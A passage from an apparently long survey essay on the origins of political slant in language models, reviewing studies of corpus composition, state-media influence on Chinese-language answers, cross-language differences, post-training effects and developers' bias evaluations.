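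A narrower version of his argument still holds. If most authors wrote "she" after "the nurse said that", a model will do best in pretraining by making "she" more likely there, even if it has learned that nurses can be men. Pretraining therefore reinforces the stereotype whether or not the model also represents the norm against using it. Something else, such as post-training or a different choice of texts, has to make the model follow that norm. The hiring results for names suggest that developers can overcome a particular bias, so no single bias is inevitable. Finding them all looks very hard, especially when nobody has thought to test for them.

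Resnik accepts that his conclusion might not hold for models trained on carefully selected text or on more than text. He also found surprisingly few systematic studies of harm to users, as opposed to bias in experiments.

As a remedy, Resnik suggests building systems that separate a word's stable meaning from the associations it has picked up. Bryson (2016), one of Narayanan's co-authors, took nearly the opposite view, that if meaning is use, the associations are part of the meaning. Separating the two is fairly easy for "nurse", since its definition doesn't mention gender. It would be much harder for "marriage" or "freedom", because people disagree about what belongs in the definition. On Freeden's account, the function of an ideology is to settle such disagreements, so whoever wrote the definitions into the system would be giving it an ideology.

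## Do models take the political positions of the text they are trained on?

Some developers publish both a model and its training text, so researchers can classify a sample of the documents by political leaning and compare the results with the model's answers to political questions. They have found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones and that the models' answers mostly lean left too. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the English-language corpora they compared are so similar. Experiments that change the training text provide clearer evidence.

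### Counting documents on the left and right

The broadest comparison comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Its 2026 version covers three open models whose pretraining corpora don't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. The researchers sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two other language models then sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral:

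| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
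| DPO mix | Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared many topics. Among the topics they didn't share, minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing were typical of the left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity and gun laws of the right-leaning ones.

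The researchers also used a language model to label each document's stance on eight kinds of policy. They scored each dataset on each policy with this formula:

score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

All six datasets leaned left on all eight issues. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it. Dividing the difference by the total (348/968) gives a score of 0.36. On free markets, deregulation and privatisation, 397 documents were in favour and 1,153 against, a score of −0.49.

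The result for free markets fits poorly with the view that a corpus repeats the ideas of the ruling class, since business owners have often campaigned for deregulation. But counting stances can't reveal assumptions that both sides share.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' political positions using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement, some reversed to detect models that agree with everything, and sampled 30 answers to each version. They then calculated how closely each model's scores on the eight issues followed those of its training data.

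Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the average correlation between their political positions was 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.88 for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Two of the three base models therefore matched their training text before post-training.

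Olmo 3's post-training data contained less political content than its pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. Stances in the instruction-tuning data were significantly stronger than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues, and stances in the preference data were significantly stronger on three. Yet the correlation between model and data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after instruction tuning, and was 0.93 after preference tuning. Preference data pairs a reply to imitate with one to avoid, so a count of its left-leaning documents is harder to interpret.

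### Why 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If a model's score on every issue were twice its corpus's score, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would be twice as one-sided. The correlation of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus, as an average of the corpus's authors would.

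Eight issues is also a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so the pairings are not independent tests.

The choice of issues makes a high correlation easy to get. Supporting the policy counts as left-leaning on four of the issues, such as the welfare state, and opposing it counts as left-leaning on the other four, such as restricting migration. A program that always took the left-leaning side with equal strength would score +1 on the first four and −1 on the others. Using the published counts for RefinedWeb, its correlation with the corpus would be 0.91, slightly higher than that of Falcon2, which was trained on it. A general lean to the left is therefore enough to produce a high correlation, even if the model learned nothing about particular issues from its corpus.

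The strongest reason for caution is that the pretraining corpora are so similar that a model would correlate with a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as strongly as with its own. The corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and the correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997. Given that figure and Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb, Falcon2's correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.83 and 0.92, even though Falcon2 wasn't trained on the Pile.

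There is a little evidence, from only one issue, that models also match the datasets in how strong their stances are on particular issues. Most of the datasets have their weakest stance on law and order, and most of the models have a very weak stance on it too.

The classifiers also make errors. On news articles that human experts had rated, the pair missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents, they missed 19% and 11%. One possible reason for the difference is that the classifiers are language models with a left slant of their own, so they label some left-leaning writing as neutral. The real imbalance may therefore be larger than the table shows. But the classifiers also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Neutral documents make up about 95% of a pretraining corpus, so even a much lower error rate among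 them could shift the ratio in either direction.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without a classifier, by counting documents from 94 major American news sites. In the three corpora that record web addresses, between 80% and 86% of these documents came from sites that publish more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. This adds little evidence of an imbalance, because 74 of the 94 sites are of that kind, and a corpus that took equally from every site would get 79% of its documents from them.

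### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

In an earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) partly separated the influence of a corpus from a general lean to the left. They compared models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those in their training corpora and those of the American public, using surveys of between 1,500 and 2,158 people. In one case, a Catholic diocese challenged New York's limits on religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court sided with the diocese, as did 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

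For each case, the researchers searched five corpora for keywords such as "lethal injection". They had Meta's Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the court's decision, then asked eight models for their own view 30 times per case. These were the clearest results:

| Model | Correlation with its corpus | Correlation with people's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Instruct | 0.63 (Dolma) | Not significant |
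| OLMo-SFT | 0.57 (Dolma) | Not significant |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 (RedPajama, an approximation of its corpus) | 0.48 (Democrats) |

The two OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, are the only models in the study that Xu and colleagues could compare with their exact pretraining corpus, Dolma. The models' answers followed Dolma significantly more closely than they followed any group of people. If the models had simply taken the Democratic side each time, their answers should have followed those of Democratic respondents most closely. This result is better evidence than the eight-issue comparison that a model picks up stances on particular questions. It also counts against the idea that a model's answers are an average of public opinion.

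A correlation of 0.63 means that the corpus accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case. For Llama 3 70B, the difference between 0.53 and 0.48 could easily be due to chance. That model also scored the documents, so its judgements could have affected both sides of the comparison.

Two models did not fit the pattern. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, had no significant correlation with any of its corpora. T0, another older model, followed overall public opinion and had no significant correlation with its corpus, but the difference between its alignment with public opinion and its alignment with its corpus was not significant.

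Similar corpora are a problem here too. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not disclosed, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR. Unlike Ceron and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data. Post-training data may contain too little about particular court cases to measure a correlation, whereas broad issues such as the environment come up more often.

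### Training the same model on different text

An experiment can avoid the problem by starting with one model and changing only the text. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), using GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. They assembled six corpora of similar size from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites and Reddit forums. They removed potentially hateful posts, continued pretraining a copy of each model on each corpus, and gave the copies the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire with economic and social scores from −10 to 10.

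Further training on left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and further training on right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side, after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most of the other changes were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Feng and colleagues suspected that the new corpora were too small, or the extra training too short, to undo what the models had already learned.

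The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because both models are tiny by current standards and RoBERTa could only show agreement by filling in a blank. But unlike the correlations, it established that the training text caused the differences in scores, because the copies of each model differed only in the text they had trained on.

### Official writing on the Chinese web

Chinese state media offer a stronger test, because researchers can trace a large amount of text to one source. China's propaganda authorities sometimes write articles centrally and direct newspapers to print them. In a 2026 Nature paper, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues combined 530,694 of these scripted articles with 198,872 from an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They used this collection in the first of six linked studies.

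They compared the articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built largely from Common Crawl, and looked for shared sequences of five words. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped with the articles so much that human readers would generally suspect copying. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was close to the overall figure.

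Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites, where people had reposted or reused the official wording. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference*, a separate study of how quotations spread in Russian media, estimates that in about 24% of the cases where another Russian outlet used a quotation after a state-controlled outlet, it did so because the state outlet had used it.

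CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, but deduplication mainly catches nearly identical pages. A page that reuses several official paragraphs among other material can remain in the dataset. The collection of official articles contained about 620,000 after deduplication, so there were roughly five matching web documents for each one.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the official articles in their models' output. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words distinctive of those articles and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The official text was therefore probably in their training data too.

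### Sixty-four thousand news articles

The text's presence in the corpus doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. For the third study, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions on up to 64,000 Chinese documents each, using scripted news for the first, unscripted state-controlled news for the second, and other documents from CulturaX for the third. They then gave all three the same instruction tuning in English.

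GPT-4o compared each retrained model's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model, which had been given the same instruction tuning. When the model was retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o rated its answers in Chinese as more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text shifted answers in this direction, but scripted news shifted them the most.

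The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model answered yes, because the central government holds power. After training on general web text, the model still described China as an autocracy, led by the Communist Party. After training on unscripted news, it answered no and described a hybrid political system. After training on scripted news, it answered that China is a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

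Both kinds of news came from state-controlled media, and the researchers matched them by topic, year and length. The extra effect of the scripted articles must therefore come largely from how officials wrote about events rather than which events they covered.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates how easily text can move a commercial model. Llama 2's original training data included little Chinese text to offset the new articles, and what a model trains on last tends to influence it most. A company would mix such articles into a far larger corpus. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but nobody has trained two commercial-sized models from scratch, one with official text and one without, and compared them.

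The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese. The effect was weaker in Korean, and English answers also changed. A government's text can therefore influence answers to people who don't read its language, though less than answers to people who do.

### The same question in another language

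If the language of a prompt makes a model draw more on text in that language, the same model should give different political answers in different languages. In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about China in both Chinese and English, translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time. For prompts that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model wasn't just more positive about everything in Chinese.

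With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. It was 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The effect was therefore no weaker in the more capable models. Some of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The fifth study repeated the test with 952 real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. In half of the ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics that the researchers sampled, the user wanted a school essay or a document for work, so people could end up submitting official phrasing as their own.

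Walker and Timoneda made the same kind of comparison in Europe. Almost all Polish text comes from Poland and almost all Swedish text from Sweden, and Poles are on average much more conservative about abortion than Swedes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave more conservative answers about abortion in Polish than in Swedish. Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was more likely to use words such as "murderer" or "monster" when asked in Polish about a woman having an abortion. Both models also gave answers more favourable to Catalan independence in Catalan than in Spanish.

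The difference also appeared when the models classified other people's text. The researchers translated 377 tweets by members of the US Congress about economics or health into both languages and asked the models to label them liberal or conservative. The labels were consistently more liberal in Swedish. A political scientist who used one of these models to sort speeches could therefore get different results depending on the language.

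Walker and Timoneda inferred the politics of the Polish and Swedish training text from public attitudes rather than measuring the text itself, so their results are consistent with the idea that models absorb the views in their training text but don't test it directly. GPT-4 was more favourable to abortion than GPT-3.5 in both languages, and the English answers went from somewhat conservative in GPT-3.5 to consistently liberal in GPT-4. Walker and Timoneda attribute these differences to OpenAI's filtering of the newer model, but the two models also differed in size and training data.

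### Thirty-seven countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with a press freedom index. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with the most press freedom, they were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

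This result is a correlation across countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark or Norway in other ways. Some have languages with little text online, which could change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to censorship. Waight and colleagues got similar results with other measures of press freedom, and mostly with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. The pattern also didn't appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same languages, so the models weren't generally inclined to praise governments in some languages. These checks rule out some other explanations, but the argument still relies heavily on the retraining experiment for evidence that text can have this effect.

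The four models in the published study are now old, but the researchers' *Cross-National Audit* repeats the audit with newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finds the same relationship. It excludes questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Refusals ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models' results are not all based on the same questions.

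For models made in China, state influence can also come through the developer. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Buyl and colleagues warn that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules all at once. The results for American models are more useful for judging the effect of training text, because Beijing doesn't regulate OpenAI or Anthropic.

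### When one publisher outweighs many authors

A government can change what a model is likely to output by writing a minority of the text about itself. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages about a national leader. Officials wrote 24, all favourable, and 76 other people wrote one each, half favourable and half unfavourable. The corpus contains 62 favourable passages and 38 unfavourable ones. A model that matched these proportions would be favourable 62% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the figure would rise to about 73%.

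Repeated wording increases the advantage, because sharpening favours the side with the more standard phrasing. A ministry can require its writers to use the same words, which independent authors rarely choose to do.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in the corpus and largely limited to one country. English is the most common language in most corpora, and no single government controls its press, so a state would probably have more difficulty influencing a model's answers in English. Institutions other than states can also meet these conditions. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way.

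Zuckerman's description of a corpus shaped by bloggers, journalists and academics may be roughly right for English. The Chinese results instead point to a single institution whose text thousands of websites repeat. Censorship also removes some of the writing that would have disagreed with it. If a model then praises the government, we learn what officials published and allowed others to publish, but very little about what Chinese people think.

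## How much of a model's slant comes from its developer?

A developer controls the corpus, the post-training and the system prompt, so a model's slant might come more from the company than from the millions of people who wrote the training text. An owner may order a political change, but a slant can also enter unintentionally, when a manager hires mostly young graduates as raters or an engineer picks a convenient dataset.

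### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

In a study whose final version appeared in 2026, Buyl and colleagues compared 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. In late 2024 they asked the models about 3,991 politically relevant people, including activists, generals and comedians. They questioned each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages its developer supports.

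The researchers measured each model's slant without asking for its opinions. They first asked the model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, using the kind of request an ordinary user might make. Then they gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how positive or negative the description was on a five-point scale. To find patterns, they had GPT-4 label each person with political tags from a set of 61, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag.

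The scores varied with the language of the question and the region the model came from. Questions in Russian, for instance, produced scores that suggested a more critical view of the West. Western models gave relatively high scores to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arabic-speaking countries gave them relatively low ones. When the researchers compared Chinese models questioned in Chinese with American models questioned in English, the American models gave much higher scores to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher scores mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

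Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Among American models questioned in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than the rest to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model favoured people linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's favoured people linked to central planning.

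These differences within one language show that the language of the prompt can't fully explain a model's slant. But they don't show how much of the slant comes from a company's views and how much from its corpus, because each company assembled its own corpus. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up more of its corpus than of Claude's. Buyl and colleagues count the selection of training text among the developer's design choices, so it is true almost by definition that a model reflects its creators' decisions. They also say that they did not aim to identify causes.

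They also did not measure what the creators believe. They knew where each company was based, but not the politics of its staff or owners. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, although Musk, Grok's owner, has long complained that rival chatbots are "woke". This result fits badly with the idea that a model mirrors its owner.

Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the ratings rather than the descriptions. Buyl and colleagues subtracted average scores, which corrects for a model that rates everything too highly, but not for one that overrates only certain kinds of people.

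### The same model before and after post-training

A cleaner test keeps the corpus fixed and compares a model before and after post-training. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made an early comparison of this kind. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They then compared the probability a model gave to each answer with how 60 groups of Americans had answered. A score of 1 means a perfect match. These are some of the scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback:

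| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

After tuning, the best-matched political group changed from moderates to liberals, and the best-matched income group from the poorest to the richest. Yet the match became worse for every group in the table, even liberals, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. If 70% of liberals answer "yes" to a question and 30% answer "no", a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.7 on this measure, while a model that picks at random scores 0.8. The tuned model had moved towards the most common liberal answers but no longer reflected the disagreement among liberals.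 For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young people with degrees, almost none of them over 65. Santurkar and colleagues did not attribute the models' slant to the raters, because OpenAI had not disclosed who worked on its commercial models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback doesn't always move a model to the left. The table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI had not built text-davinci-003 directly on davinci.

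A newer paper, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), compares matched pairs, the base and tuned versions of three models, on the policy questions from two large American election surveys. On its scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 7B to the left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. All three finished close to the average strong Democrat. Llama's base model already scored −1.73, so more than half of its final distance from zero was present before post-training.

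Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the slant or greatly amplifies it. They scored only the most common answer from each version, so a base model that chose the liberal answer 60% of the time would already have counted as liberal on that question. Sharpening that preference would not have changed the score, so post-training must have changed the most common answer on many questions.

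This can be true even though Ceron and colleagues found that the base versions of Olmo 3 and Falcon2 already followed their left-leaning corpora, because their correlations describe the pattern of a model's leanings across issues, not how far it leans. A base model's score near the centre can also mean that it handles survey questions badly. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one model because its base version always chose the first option. The other three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. After post-training, their answers were about as consistent as a strong partisan's, so the developers had increased what Converse called constraint, probably unintentionally.

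Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, let models answer at length and got a different result. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" by calling access a right. Its politics changed with the prompt, as expected of a model that imitates many authors. The tuned model described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of abortion. Tam therefore suspects that the left lean in other studies comes from tests that force a choice.

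That may explain some of it, but a user who asks which of two policies to support also forces the model to choose. Llama's output was balanced, but Tam found that the internal pattern distinguishing Democratic from Republican text had survived post-training, and earlier experiments had made the tuned model write partisan text by amplifying that pattern. So a developer can train a model to sound balanced without removing the leaning that appears when it has to pick a side.

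### How a dataset becomes a slant

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed several models through post-training to see when their stances changed. They asked the models 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early in instruction tuning, and its direction depended on the dataset. When the researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they trained it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, the neutral share rose by 1 point and support for immigration rose by 15. Preference tuning then usually changed the model's stances less, because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets expressed nearly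 the same stances. It could have a larger effect when the researchers built a dataset in which the two replies expressed different stances.

WildChat's replies came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A company that trains on them may therefore pass on OpenAI's caution without choosing to. In practice, a model's slant can come from several developers, including one that had no part in building it.

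In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly an imbalance in such data affects a model. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and built 11 training sets in which one party's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did the same for pairs of educational and religious groups, and trained three base models with five combinations of methods.

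All five combinations exaggerated the imbalance on the questions that the training covered. With 70% Democratic answers in the training set, for example, a model would typically give the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time, whereas an ideal model trained with cross-entropy would match the 70%. The exaggeration remained when the researchers compared full probabilities and not just top answers. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions that weren't in the training set. Letting the models reason before answering brought the results close to the training proportions.

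Removing a slant was sometimes harder than creating it. A second round of instruction tuning on balanced answers worked for every version of Llama 3.1 8B that Liu and colleagues tried, but preference tuning on balanced answers left much of the slant in place. Smaller models trained on a slanted model's output also picked up its slant, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions.

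Commercial post-training probably has a weaker effect, because every example in these experiments was an opinion question, while only a few percent of the real post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined was political.

Post-training seems to affect stereotypes much less than stances. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested how often a small model, OLMo 2 1B, gave a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. It did so 59.1% of the time after instruction tuning, 59.9% after preference tuning and 59.4% after 1,400 steps of further reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier dialect experiments, in which models' associations changed much less than their explicit statements.

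### What developers are aiming for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and that care includes following relevant social norms. These aims are nonpartisan, but applying them can require political judgement, such as deciding which norms are relevant when a user asks about pronouns. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers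 and so give little guidance on hard cases.

The company's political aim is more specific. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the principle that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". To test this, the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 then graded the replies for five faults:

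- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored no worse than 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal prompts pulled the answers away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

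OpenAI's test is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the company wrote the standard and used its own model for the grading. Someone also has to decide which views are "legitimate" enough to cover. Many of the topics came from the platforms of the main American parties, so this test would also miss assumptions that both parties share.

Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposite political sides, and checks whether both get equally good help. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Anthropic's automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model can therefore be rated even-handed by one grader even if it fulfills only one side's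 request.

Buyl and colleagues, citing Gramsci among others, doubt that anyone can define neutrality without taking a position. They would prefer regulators to require transparency about design choices and to prevent a few models from dominating, so that models with different outlooks can compete.

xAI has been more open about wanting to change its chatbot's politics. In July 2025 it added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed it after the antisemitic posts described earlier. The company's own explanation blamed outdated code that had added further instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The persona account offers a possible reason why such instructions can go so wrong. In the corpus, people who enjoy giving offence often hold other extreme views, so an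 instruction to be offensive may bring those views with it.

xAI's Grok models are on average the most conservative of the 43 models that Aldahoul and colleagues studied, though every model they compared with voters was still on the Democratic side of the scale. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the outlook a model gets from its corpus is not very hard to change, at least in answers to known questions. By changing only the training answers, they produced versions of one model that ranged from never siding with Democrats to doing so 99% of the time. Zuckerman took Musk's difficulties as evidence that a corpus's outlook is very hard to change, but xAI may have struggled because it is harder to shift a general-purpose chatbot without unwanted side effects.

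The US government has also tried to influence developers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. White House guidance in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The order does not regulate what companies offer to the public.

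### Would a truthful model lean left?

One rival explanation of the test results is that chatbots score as left-leaning because they get the facts right. If that is true, the slant comes from neither the developer's politics nor the politics of the people who wrote the training text, and the order's two standards could conflict.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examines reward models, the programs that score replies during preference tuning. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained new ones only to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of the base model Pythia and four datasets of facts, which covered science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They had the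 reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The details of this result count against the view that slant follows from facts. At most about 2% of any collection was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed the political items they found before training, so the reward models learned little or nothing about the disputed policies from the facts themselves. The lean must have come largely from associations that the base models already had, or from accidents in the data.

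Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. A model trained to reward true statements might learn to reward statements that resemble claims presented as settled in its corpus. A developer trying to make a model truthful would then bring out the slant of the people who wrote the corpus. Fulay and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they leave the cause open.

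The pattern across topics also counts against the factual reading, which predicts the strongest lean where scientific evidence is most one-sided. In the reward models trained on facts, the lean on climate change did not differ significantly from the overall lean. The models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. On the death penalty and taxes, they gave right-leaning statements higher scores.

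Style could explain some of the result. False statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words such as "not", for example. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple program that looked only at short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which other language models had written, but showed no clear relationship to the results for the other three collections. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have argued the left's side more fluently, although the researchers told it to keep each pair similar in style and length.

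Accuracy could still explain a model's left-leaning answers to particular questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. A better test would include established facts that are awkward for each side. For example, most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, so a model that leans left only because it is accurate should agree with the right on that question.

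## Do models' answers sit at the median of political opinion?

A political position can only be in the middle relative to a particular group. Tax-funded health care for everyone is a left-wing demand in the United States and the existing system in Sweden. A chatbot that supported it would be left of centre in the United States and close to the centre in Sweden, so anyone who says that models' answers sit at the median has to say which population's median they mean.

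The median could be that of the training corpus or that of a country's public. In the pretraining data that Ceron and colleagues examined, about 95% of documents took neither side, so the median document was neutral. Most of the rest leaned left, so the median among those documents did too. Models can follow their corpus more closely than they follow the public, as Xu and colleagues found with court cases. On a yes-or-no question, the median voter holds the majority's view. If 55% of voters support the death penalty, a model that always supports it is at the median, even though it never expresses the view of the other 45%.

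Political parties have their own median, which can shift if larger parties are given more weight. The median opinion worldwide may be far from what an American or a Swede would call moderate, because most people live outside rich Western countries.

### Balance, refusal and centrism

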